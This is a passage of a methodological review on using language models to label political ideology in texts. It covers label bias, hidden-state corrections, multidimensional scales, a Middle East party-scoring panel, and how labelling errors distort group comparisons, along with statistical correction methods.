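A model can mislabel a text even when it has picked up the relevant differences between texts. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They used tweets that people had labelled left, centre or right on twelve issues. In the breakdown the paper shows, Qwen-2.5-7B labelled nearly all of the tweets left. Yet the tweets' hidden states lay roughly in order from left to centre to right along one direction. Xia and colleagues conclude that much of the error comes from the final step, which turns hidden states into a label.

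Their correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its raw scores for the three labels, $z_L$, $z_C$ and $z_R$, just before it picks one:

$$\hat z_L = z_L - s - \tfrac{1}{2}g \qquad \hat z_C = z_C + \mu g \qquad \hat z_R = z_R + \mu s - \tfrac{1}{2}g$$

A small formula calculates the numbers $s$ and $g$ from the model's hidden state for each tweet. A positive $s$ shifts the scores from left toward right, while $g$, which is never negative, shifts them from both ends toward the centre. The constant $\mu$, between 0 and 1, limits how much the centre and right scores rise. If a tweet has raw scores of 2.0 for left, 1.5 for centre and 1.2 for right, the model answers "left". With $s = 0.6$, $g = 0$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the scores become 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. Centre and right now tie ahead of left, and a slightly larger $s$ would make the answer "right".

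Xia and colleagues trained the formula on 20% of the human labels, which raised accuracy from 45% to 66% for Qwen and from 47% to 67% for Llama-3-8B. Putting five labelled examples of each category in the prompt had raised accuracy by only 4 and 7 points, respectively. Average F1 rose less than accuracy did, from 0.37 to 0.48 for Qwen, so some of the gain may come from the formula learning how common each label is.

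The initial failure also can't have been as complete as it appears in the breakdown. A model that always answered "left" would score zero on the other two categories, so its average F1 could not exceed 0.33.

The correction brings the model closer to whoever supplied the labels, but does not necessarily make it neutral. Xia and colleagues present it as a way to match individual annotators, so it could also fit a model to a partisan's view of where the centre lies.

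### Ratings of news outlets

A model can label ideology well and still treat left and right differently when judging reliability. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news sites and asked for each site's political orientation and reliability. The orientation labels agreed strongly with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites. But among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

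Loru and colleagues suggest that this comes from associations in the training data rather than from partisan preference. In their account, extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in that data, so the models confuse ordinary right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. The keywords that the models gave as reasons fit this account, since right-leaning terms appeared mostly in descriptions of unreliable sites. If they are right, making a model's own opinions more centrist wouldn't necessarily break the association between words and reliability.

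### Five models on television news

The strongest evidence that a model's political leaning need not determine a study's results comes from *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), which measured the slant of 408,464 American television news episodes on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). GPT-4o scored 10,000 episodes in segments of about 800 words, and a smaller network trained on those scores scored the rest. Fox News scored further from the neutral 50 than MSNBC did, and it shifted to the right after each presidential election, whichever party won.

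To check whether GPT-4o's political leaning had produced these results, Dutta and colleagues scored the 10,000 episodes again with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1. Earlier work had reported different leanings for these models, with Grok and Llama 4 to the right of the others, but all the main findings held.

The models' scores differed, but not as their reported leanings would predict. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores at both ends, and Gemini and DeepSeek gave more central ones. Llama 4 scored episodes slightly further left. Grok and Llama 4 were both reported to lean right, so if that lean shifted labels in a consistent direction, their scores should have moved the same way.

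### Why agreement doesn't rule out a shared error

Five models that agree could still all be wrong in the same direction. Split the tilt of model $j$ into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $d_j$ of its own. Leaving out the random error, two models' scores for the same text differ by

$$s_1 - s_2 = (t + c + d_1) - (t + c + d_2) = d_1 - d_2$$

Comparing models can't measure the tilt they share, because it cancels out in the comparison. Choosing models with different leanings helps only if the cause of the tilt also differs between them.

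Different models may tilt their labels in similar ways, because their own political leanings are similar. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that the models it tested leaned left to a similar degree, and suggests that they draw on similar data. In Barmettler's study, the flagship models of 19 families agreed with one another on the questionnaire more than Swiss politicians agreed with members of their own party (92.3% against 88.6%). These results describe the models' own answers and don't show whether their labels are also similar.

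A political tilt shared by all the models could distort how far each station appears to be from neutral. From 2017 to 2020, Fox's median score averaged 74.9, which is 24.9 points right of neutral, and MSNBC's averaged 34.3, which is 15.7 points left. If every model scored every episode 4.6 points too far right, both stations would actually be 20.3 points from neutral. A model that mistook a left-of-centre position for the centre would err in this direction. Changes over time are less vulnerable to this problem, because subtracting one score from another cancels a constant tilt. Such a tilt can't explain why MSNBC moved 11.8 points left after 2016 while Fox moved 6.3 points right.

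Human raters have to check the midpoint. Three research assistants rated 250 segments, and their average ratings correlated with GPT-4o's scores at 0.92. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant shift, however, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants might share a liberal bias with the model.

### How to test for a tilt

A direct test would use pairs of texts that mirror each other. One might say "The city should raise business taxes by 2% to pay for more buses", and the other "The city should cut business taxes by 2%, even if that means fewer buses". On a scale with midpoint $m$, a model without a tilt should place the two equally far from the middle. For $n$ pairs of left-wing texts $L_i$ and right-wing texts $R_i$, the tilt is

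$$b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{s(L_i) + s(R_i)}{2} - m$$

On a seven-point scale, scores of 3 and 7 average 5, one point right of the midpoint. Scores of 1 and 7 average 4, so a model that exaggerates both sides equally has no tilt when measured by its average score.

The texts should name no parties or politicians, and each side should include as many texts that support something as texts that oppose something, to avoid the problem with SemEval2016. Making the two texts in a pair equally strong is hard, because a 2% tax cut may be routine in one country and radical in another. Raters from the left and the right should therefore judge each pair before any model does, and the researcher should drop the pairs the raters can't agree on.

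Invented pairs can't show how a model handles real articles, so the researcher also needs human-labelled texts. The researcher needs separate error rates for left and right too, because two models with the same overall accuracy can make their errors on different groups. If each model labels 100 left-wing, 100 centrist and 100 right-wing articles with 80% accuracy, one might make 20 errors in each group, and the other 5 on the left, 20 in the centre and 35 on the right.

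Totals can be just as misleading. In Kotte's audit, the model Zephyr labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the human labels. But it had missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two errors canceled out.

Comparing a model's error rates on left-leaning and right-leaning articles requires more labelled texts than most validation samples contain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 15% and 25%, a researcher needs about 250 articles on each side.

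## What does a single left–right score leave out?

Most people would agree that a plan to raise business taxes is further left than a plan to cut them, but a text that calls for both higher business taxes and a ban on abortion has no obvious place on a left–right scale. Placing it on a single scale requires two assumptions. The first is that positions on different issues move together, so that a party's view on taxes is a good guide to its view on abortion. The second is that "left" and "right" mean the same thing in every country and period a researcher compares.

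### Three parties with the same score

Suppose that three parties have positions on economic and social issues, each running from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Party A wants high taxes and strict abortion laws, party B wants the opposite, and party C is in the middle on both. If $e$ is the economic position, $c$ the social position and $w$ the weight given to economics, the combined score is

$$s = we + (1-w)c$$

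| Party | Economic | Social | Equal weights | 0.7 on economics | 0.3 on economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, all three parties score 5, even though A and B disagree about nearly everything. Party A is to the left of B when economics has a weight of 0.7, and to the right of B when that weight is 0.3.

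None of these weights is the correct one. A model that has to give one number in effect applies some weight, but readers can't tell which from the number, and the weight may vary between texts and models.

Comparing the scores with expert ratings may not reveal the model's weighting either. A party at 3 on both dimensions scores 3 whatever the weight. If most parties in a sample are left on both dimensions or right on both, a model that gives economics a weight of 0.7 will agree closely with experts who give it 0.3, even though their scores for A and B differ by 2.4 points.

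The Manifesto Project's public RILE formula counts sentences, so the weight of each issue depends on how much a party writes about it. Suppose a party's manifesto has 300 left-wing sentences on the economy and 100 right-wing sentences on social policy. The party scores as left-wing, but if its next manifesto has 100 sentences on the economy and 300 on social policy, it scores as right-wing without having changed any policy.

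### Recovering the weights

A researcher can estimate a model's weights by having it score the components separately and testing how well they predict the overall score. Dutta and colleagues did this with their scores for television news. They read GPT-4o's explanations of its scores and picked out eight recurring features. GPT-4o then marked each feature as present or absent in each segment, and a linear regression estimated how much each one moved the score. Inflammatory language and fact-based reporting hardly mattered. These are the other six, on the scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative):

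| Feature of the segment | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Reinforces Republican views | +17.1 |
| Is negative about Democratic views | +8.6 |
| Blames Democrats | +6.8 |
| Reinforces Democratic views | −10.4 |
| Blames Republicans | −9.1 |
| Is negative about Republican views | −8.2 |

The eight features explain 73% of the variation in the scores, compared with 80% for a neural network using the whole transcript. A segment with none of the features scores about 50. One that only reinforces Republican views should score 67.6, and one that only criticises and blames Democrats should score 65.8. The overall score therefore barely distinguishes supporting one party's views from attacking the other party, and researchers studying how hostile coverage affects viewers need that distinction.

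Fox News reinforced Republican views more often (69.8% of segments) than it was negative about Democratic views (61.6%), while MSNBC was negative about Republican views more often (52.5%) than it reinforced Democratic ones (39.3%).

The weights are also uneven, since reinforcing Republican views moves the score much further than reinforcing Democratic ones. Perhaps the Republican-leaning segments take stronger positions, which a yes-or-no feature can't record, or GPT-4o reacts to them more strongly. When Dutta and colleagues used human labels to correct the model's, the effects were 21.4 points for Republican views and 11.2 for Democratic ones. The asymmetry is therefore not unique to GPT-4o, although the human raters could share its bias.

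A two-dimensional scale can have hidden weights too. The Political Compass, a 62-question online test, places people on an economic and a social axis. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked out the weights from the results. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moved the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47, because fewer questions count toward the economic axis. For a model that answers at random, the standard deviation is about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one, so an unusual economic score is more likely to be noise than an unusual social one.

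### Where one dimension works

A single number is easy to report and compare, and it loses little when positions on one issue closely predict positions on others. Political scientists who place legislators by their votes usually find that one left–right dimension accounts for most of the variation, especially in recent votes in the US Congress. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that a second dimension helps in some legislatures and periods, so researchers use the data to determine how many dimensions they need.

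But a good fit to votes is weak evidence that one dimension is enough for texts. *Two Fault Lines* cites a 2014 study by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, who showed that one dimension fits votes well when parties are strongly polarised, even if legislators differ on several issues. For example, if every member of two parties always votes with the party, one dimension predicts every vote, including those of members who privately disagree with their party on trade, though their speeches may still show the disagreement.

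Americans seem to share an idea of left and right. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, asked Americans to place opinion statements on a left–right scale. The placements were noisy but largely consistent across observers, and information about the speaker didn't change that. This supports using a single score to measure where Americans would place a statement, but it doesn't show that the speaker holds the other views that usually go with that statement.

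Sabin-Miller and colleagues also measured people's own ideology in several ways. The measures were strongly consistent, but people looked more centrist and more liberal when the measure used their views on policies instead of labels such as "conservative". Even a single left–right score therefore depends on what it is calculated from.

### Economic and social positions

European political scientists often pair the economic dimension with GAL–TAN, which runs from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Golub and Padó describe a broad consensus that capturing party positions takes more than one axis, although most computational work uses only one. In their manifesto data, RILE and GAL–TAN scores correlate at 0.48. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, about a third of manifestos are, like those of parties A and B, to the left of average on one scale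 and to the right on the other.

Measuring the second dimension, GAL–TAN, isn't much harder than measuring left–right position. The best classifiers Golub and Padó trained achieved rank correlations with the human-coded scores of 0.88 for RILE, the left–right scale, and 0.84 for GAL–TAN. Training one classifier on both scales generally didn't help, though Golub and Padó had expected it to because the scales are related.

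Asking a language model for the RILE and GAL–TAN labels in one prompt gave worse results than asking for each separately. Golub and Padó tested Olmo 3, a small open model, without giving it examples. Its rank correlations were 0.67 for RILE and 0.53 for GAL–TAN with separate prompts, and 0.61 and 0.48 with a joint prompt. A larger model might do better with a joint prompt, but separate prompts are the safer choice until someone has tested this.

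Models may also link the dimensions more strongly than a particular text justifies. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) told models to adopt personas that combined economic views with views on government authority, then gave them a political questionnaire. The models generally ended up nearer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the two mixed ones, though Grok 4.3 was an exception. These were the models' own answers rather than labels for texts, but a model with a similar habit in labelling would guess party A's social policy from its economic policy and get it wrong.

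Two dimensions may not be enough either. In *Political Ideology and Polarization* (2021), Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues began with an economic and a social dimension for American news articles about the federal budget. A pilot with 300 articles showed that tariffs and import quotas didn't fit these dimensions, because a supporter of free markets at home may want protection from foreign competitors. So the researchers added a third dimension for trade and foreign affairs.

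*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* places models and Spanish parties on the economic and GAL–TAN axes. The models are closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties, ERC and Junts. The Socialists oppose Catalan independence and the other two support it, so the models' closeness to all three on these axes doesn't show their position on independence, an issue that has dominated Spanish politics for years.

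*A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right* (Joseph, Williams and Lazer, 2026) argues that adding axes doesn't solve the problem. One example is a 2020 tweet that includes the line "Can't fix racism with more racism." The paper connects the tweet to color-blind ideology, which broadly holds that the United States has moved beyond race. A position on a scale could show that the tweet is right of centre, but not which beliefs about racism it expresses or how its author justifies them.

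Joseph and colleagues propose an alternative to a single left–right score, which is to map the values, attitudes, beliefs and justifications that make up each ideology. This gives a fuller description, but the researcher must first decide which ideologies exist and what belongs to each, and they acknowledge that scholars dispute the boundaries. Researchers also can't use the map to directly compare how far two parties are from the centre, which is often why they use a scale.

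### The same words with different meanings

Even a scheme with many dimensions needs someone to decide which end of each is the left. *Ideology Takes Multiple Looks* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced MITweet, a set of 12,594 tweets labeled on twelve facets of ideology. On the Personal Right facet, support for individual rights counts as right-leaning. A tweet that defends abortion rights with the words "Being pro-life requires being pro-choice" is therefore labeled "right" on that facet and "left" on two others. Of the Black Lives Matter tweets that concern Personal Right, 87.6% are labeled "right".

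This choice follows a tradition, since the right has often championed the individual against the state, but many Americans would call those tweets left-wing. In the study by Xia and colleagues described earlier, which used MITweet, Llama-3-8B's F1 on the Personal Right facet was only 0.07. That facet has 3,104 "right" labels, which make up 18% of all the left, centre and right labels in the dataset. Some of the apparent leftward error in that study may therefore be a disagreement about which end of the facet to call left and which to call right.

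Xia and colleagues also expanded the prompt to explain what left, centre and right mean for each facet. This raised accuracy by about four percentage points for both models, but average F1 fell by about 0.04. As in the earlier codebook tests, written definitions didn't reliably change how the models labelled texts.

The same words can also mean different things in different countries. Golub and Padó note that critics fault RILE and GAL–TAN for applying one codebook to all countries and periods. A difference between two countries' average scores may come from the codebook, because a policy that marks a party as left-wing in one country may be uncontroversial in the other.

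### Sixteen axes for the Middle East

The left–right scale is least helpful where parties compete over other questions. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, the independent researcher Tarek Gara argues that this is true of the Middle East and North Africa, where a single scale can't capture a party's views on religion in the state, the Palestinian question and normalising relations with Israel. Many important parties there have also never published a manifesto.

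Gara therefore defined sixteen axes. Some are familiar, such as economic policy, social freedom and civil liberties. Others are regional, such as pan-Arabism, the stance toward Iran and whether seats and offices should be shared out by religious community. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3, scored 80 parties in 15 countries from −10 to +10 on each axis that applied. Each model ran in a fresh session without access to the other models' scores.

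The models received no party documents and answered from what they had learned in training, so the results are closer to the name-only party scores discussed earlier than to scores of a text. The models were told to judge parties that had held power by their record on democracy, civil liberties and press freedom, and other parties by their declared position.

The models agreed closely overall, with an alpha of 0.86 when Gara treated the scores as evenly spaced numbers and 0.87 when he used only their order. Agreement varied a good deal between axes, though:

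| Axis | Parties scored | Average gap between two models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian question | 80 | 1.3 |
| Social freedom | 80 | 1.8 |
| Economic policy | 80 | 2.0 |
| Stance toward the regime | 76 | 2.9 |
| Pan-Arabism | 66 | 3.2 |
| Sectarian power-sharing | 11 | 4.0 |

Gara acknowledges that agreement is weakest on several of the regional axes that were the main reason for building the panel.

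The alpha of 0.86 also pools all sixteen axes, which can make the models look better than they are. If nearly every party in a region scores about +8 on Palestinian rights and −8 on alignment with the West, two models that gave every party those same scores would get a high alpha without telling any two parties apart. An alpha for each axis would show how well the models distinguish between parties.

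### What written definitions change

Gara tested the effect of his definitions by having Gemini and Grok score parties twice, first with only the names of the two ends of each axis and then with full definitions. The scores moved by an average of 1.8 points on the 21-point scale, and 19% moved by three points or more. On the liberal democracy axis, one model moved Israel's Likud party from +4 to −3 once the definition covered how a party uses power as well as whether it holds elections.

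The average gap between the two models' scores also fell, from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a comparison with eight models, the average gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

The models' closer agreement under Gara's definitions doesn't prove that the definitions clarify the scale, because an arbitrary definition could also bring the models closer. If models had to score parties by the first letter of their names, for example, they would agree almost perfectly. Gara argues that an arbitrary definition would have moved the scores without increasing agreement. Later in the paper, he accepts part of the objection, saying that the test can't separate agreement on the truth from agreement on whatever the definitions suggest.

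### Why a blank is not a zero

Some questions don't apply to some parties. Pan-Arabism isn't a meaningful issue for a Jewish Israeli party, and sectarian power-sharing matters mainly in countries such as Lebanon and Iraq. Gara leaves these scores blank because a zero would place the party in the middle of a dispute it has no part in.

Coding parties as zero on a question that doesn't apply to them can greatly change a region's average. If two of ten parties score +8 and +6 on power-sharing and the question doesn't apply to the other eight, the average is 7 when those eight are excluded. Coding them as zero lowers it to 1.4, which makes the region appear almost neutral on the issue.

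Like the manifesto sentences discussed earlier, off-topic tweets need a label separate from "center". Only 68 of the 12,594 tweets in MITweet concern relations between church and state. Liu and colleagues label the rest "unrelated" on that facet and keep "center" for tweets that express a centrist view. Merging the two labels would have classified more than 99% of the tweets as centrist on church and state.

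Other labelling schemes make the same distinction under different names. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) defines separate economic and social dimensions and lets the model mark either one as not engaged. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) has separate categories for "moderate" and "unclear" posts.

*Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single "neutral" label for posts with no clear leaning, including informational and ambiguous ones. It found that left- and right-wing posts about the 2024 US election were more toxic than neutral ones. Because the label doesn't separate centrist opinions from news updates, we can't tell whether centrists are politer than partisans or news updates are just less toxic than opinions.

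### Which regime?

The largest disagreement in Gara's panel concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and now rules the country. On the axis from anti-regime to pro-regime, five models gave it −9 or −10, and four gave it between +7 and +8. The models' explanations stated the same facts, but "the regime" meant the Ba'athist government in the explanations for the low scores and the group's own government in those for the high scores.

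The mean of the nine scores is about −2, which would hide the split, as an average would for the satirical column earlier. The median is −9, but it would jump to about +7 if one of the five models changed its interpretation. When scores diverge this widely, as they did for 5% of the scored positions, Gara publishes a range instead of a single score.

The models disagreed in a similar way about Ennahda, a Tunisian party that opposes President Kais Saied's current order but defends the constitutional order that followed the 2011 revolution. Gara had three language models classify the source of disagreement in the 22 most divided cases on this axis. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. These shares are rough because the classifiers were themselves language models and agreed on only 76% of their pairwise judgements.

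Gara concludes that a more precise definition can't remove this disagreement, because choosing which order counts is a political judgement. But a researcher could ask separate questions about the old order and the new one. This would give each score a clear meaning, though it wouldn't settle which order is legitimate.

### Scores from documents

In a pilot, Gara had one model score parties from cited documents instead of from memory. The model scored 117 positions both ways. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.65 and differed by an average of 3.7 points, and 44% of the scores moved by three points or more. Each model's average gap from the other models was smaller, between 1.9 and 2.3 points. In this small sample, giving a model the documents changed the scores more than switching to another model did.

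The pilot doesn't show which scores are better. The documents may have corrected a stereotype, or they may have been too few or too flattering to represent the party. But the pilot does suggest that the panel's high agreement reflects similar prior information about the parties, and that the agreement might not hold once the panel reads what the parties wrote.

American-built and Chinese-built models also gave similar scores. On every axis, the gap between them was at most about 0.3 points larger than the usual gap between models from the same country. This is some evidence against a specifically American bias, but the models may all have learned from similar coverage of the region.

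Settling the matter requires more human raters, since Gara is the only one on the panel. He also chose the axes and wrote the definitions, so the models' agreement with his ratings may only show that they followed his instructions. He plans a round in which other people score the parties without seeing the models' answers. Until then, the 0.86 is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

### What more dimensions cost

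Adding dimensions is cheap when a model does the scoring, but someone still has to check the scores against human labels. Two datasets with human labels show how much work that involves:

| | Sinno and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 3 | 12 |
| Labelled texts | 721 paragraphs | 12,594 tweets |
| Labelling effort | about 150 hours | 56 people, three per tweet |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.39 to 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

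Annotating Sinno and colleagues' paragraphs took 150 hours, or about 12 minutes each. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for foreign affairs, 0.44 for economics and 0.39 for social issues. Liu and colleagues' team labelled about 17,000 tweets to get the final set. Three people judged whether each tweet was relevant to each of twelve facets, which took more than 600,000 decisions, not counting the choices between left, centre and right.

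The table doesn't show that twelve dimensions produce better agreement than three, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Sinno and colleagues used news reports from 1947 to 1974 about the federal budget, many of which quote both sides. Liu and colleagues chose tweets on controversial topics and trained annotators until they reached a target level of agreement. They then discarded about a quarter of the tweets because the annotators disagreed too much, so MITweet doesn't test models on the hardest cases.

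Liu and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.83, which counts each facet equally. The average falls to 0.78 when each facet is weighted by the number of tweets about it, because agreement tends to be lower on the common facets.

The extra labels record differences that a single label would lose. In 78.3% of the articles Sinno and colleagues studied, at least two paragraph labels differed in direction, such as liberal on trade but conservative or neutral on the budget. That share would be lower without the neutral labels, but one label for the whole article would still often misdescribe part of it.

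A researcher who adds a dimension also can't assume that a classifier will be as accurate on it as on the dimensions it was trained on. In *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, small classifiers trained on MITweet had an average F1 of about 0.51 when the training data covered every facet, but only about 0.28 on facets left out of training. If left and right meant the same thing on every facet, the drop should have been much smaller.

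Each new dimension therefore needs its own human check, which takes a lot of reading when the dimension is rare. At the rate in MITweet, someone would have to read about 18,500 tweets to find 100 about church and state. Selecting tweets by keyword would save most of that reading, but it would miss those that discuss the issue in unexpected words, which are probably also the hardest for a model to label.

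## How do labelling errors change the conclusions of a study?

Researchers usually label texts to compare groups, such as two parties or two newspapers, and tend to calculate the difference as if every label were correct. The result depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but mostly on whether the model makes the same errors in both groups.

### Errors that are the same in both groups

Suppose a model labels sentences as right-wing or not. Its sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of right-wing sentences that it labels right-wing (the same thing as recall). Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of the other sentences that it correctly leaves out. If a party's true share of right-wing sentences is $p$, the model reports a share $q$, made up of the right-wing sentences it catches and the others it wrongly flags:

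$$q = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p) = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,p$$

When $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for two parties, the term $(1-Sp)$ cancels out of the difference between them:

$$q_1 - q_2 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_2)$$

If a model correctly labels 85% of right-wing sentences (its sensitivity) and 90% of all other sentences (its specificity), it will understate the difference between two parties. For a party whose sentences are 60% right-wing, the model labels 51 of every 100 sentences right-wing correctly and 4 wrongly, so the measured share is 55%. For a party with a true share of 40%, it labels 34 correctly and 6 wrongly, so the measured share is 40%. The true difference of 20 points shrinks to 15, a factor of 0.75, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

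The second party's share is exactly right only because the missed sentences and the wrongly flagged ones cancel out, as they did in Kotte's audit.

As long as $Se + Sp$ is greater than 1, errors of this kind shrink a difference but don't reverse it. The smaller difference is harder to detect, so a study needs about 80% more sentences to find the 15-point difference than to find the 20-point one. A researcher who knows both rates can correct for the shrinkage by solving the first equation for $p$. For the first party, this gives (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.75, or 60%.

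### Errors that differ by group

Now take two parties with the same true share, and a model that labels party A's sentences right-wing too readily and party B's too reluctantly:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Share the model reports | 57.5% | 42.5% |

The model produced a 15-point difference between two identical parties. Its average accuracy over the two parties in the earlier example was also 87.5%, so accuracy can't show whether a model shrinks a real difference or creates a false one. Accuracy counts missed and wrongly flagged sentences together, whereas the reported share depends on which of the two is more common. Labelling more sentences doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

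*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. In a simple comparison of two equally large groups, a 5% error rate can shift the difference by at most 10 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse many real differences. If one group makes up only 5% of the texts, the shift has practically no limit, because the model could mislabel that entire group and still be 95% accurate.

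Such errors occurred in the party-cue experiment discussed earlier, where the share of positive labels for the same immigration statements was about 30 points higher under the Greens' name than under the Freedom Party's. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that GPT-4o also agreed more closely with human coders when statements carried the Social Democrats' name (an alpha of 0.68) than when they carried the Freedom Party's (0.37).

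In a real study, the error would probably be smaller, because the name normally fits the text. But the error would be easy to overlook, because it would exaggerate a difference the researcher already expected to find.

A simulation by Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, shows how little accuracy says about the size of the damage. They invented 10,000 patient records and estimated how much a new drug raises the odds of a bad reaction, using labels from three simulated labellers:

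| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more reactions among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more reactions among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth, because its errors had nothing to do with the drug.

### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published research, including stance detection and the ideology of manifestos, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. An example could be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones.

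For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These are the results for the best model, the worst model and labels picked at random:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
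| No significant difference where human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did. Random labels mostly hide differences, so this suggests that many of the model's errors were related to the groups being compared.

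The rates are high partly because a conclusion counts as wrong even if the p-value only moves from 0.04 to 0.06. Wrong conclusions were most common near the 5% threshold, but they remained frequent well away from it, and a reversed direction can't be dismissed as a small shift across the threshold. About half of the hypotheses split the texts by a keyword, such as "Trump". Models may react to the keyword itself, which could produce more group-related errors than a comparison of, say, older and younger authors.

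Higher F1 generally went with fewer wrong conclusions, so current models probably lead to fewer of them than GPT-4o did. But on the essay classification task, some combinations of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite an F1 of 0.93.

Baumann and colleagues also tested how much a dishonest researcher could change the results by trying every model and prompt and reporting only one combination. For 94% of hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false difference in about 70% of cases and hide a real one in about 68%. They therefore recommend that researchers choose the models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they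 tried.

Yang and Wang later found the same problem in a published political science result. The original study concluded from crowd workers' labels that Russian state television linked Russian officials with good economic news more often than with bad. When Yang and Wang relabelled the news with eight models, the labels from two of them, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed the finding. A researcher who used either model alone could have published the opposite conclusion. The original result may still be wrong, because the crowd workers may have made mistakes too.

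Choosing the model that agrees best with people doesn't reliably solve this. Yang and Wang also rescored pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. Relative to the human graders' scores, the model that correlated best with them (0.73) underestimated the programme's effect by more than a model with a correlation of 0.65 did.

### Correcting an average with human labels

Labelling a random sample by hand shows how far the model's average is off, and the researcher can then subtract that error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their version of this *Prediction-Powered Inference*, or PPI. Suppose a model labels $N$ texts, and both the model and people label another $n$ texts drawn at random from the same collection. Write $f$ for the model's label and $Y$ for the human one, each 1 for right-wing and 0 otherwise. The corrected share is

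$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f(X_j) - Y_j\right)$$

The texts $\tilde X_i$ have only model labels, and the texts $X_j$ have both kinds. The second average, called the rectifier, estimates how many percentage points too high the model's share is.

Suppose the model labels 55% of 10,000 speeches right-wing. In a random sample of 500 more speeches, the model labels 280 right-wing and people label 250 right-wing, so the rectifier is 30/500, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 55% gives a corrected share of 49%.

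The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. If the model wrongly flagged 45 speeches in the sample and missed 15, the margin is 3.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 50% with a margin of 4.4 points, and it would take about 970 of them to match the corrected estimate. The uncorrected model labels would give 55% with a margin of only 1 point, which looks the most precise but excludes the corrected figure.

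A study that compares parties has to make this correction for each party separately. In the example of the two identical parties, the model's share is 7.5 points too high for A and 7.5 points too low for B. These errors average to zero, so a single correction for both parties would leave the false 15-point difference in place. Separate corrections would bring both parties back to 50%.

The corrected estimate can be worse than the human labels alone if the model is poor, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. The remedy is to multiply every $f$ in the formula by a weight $\lambda$. At 0 the model's labels drop out, and at 1 the formula is unchanged. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the weight for an average:

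$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{\text{Var}(f)}$$

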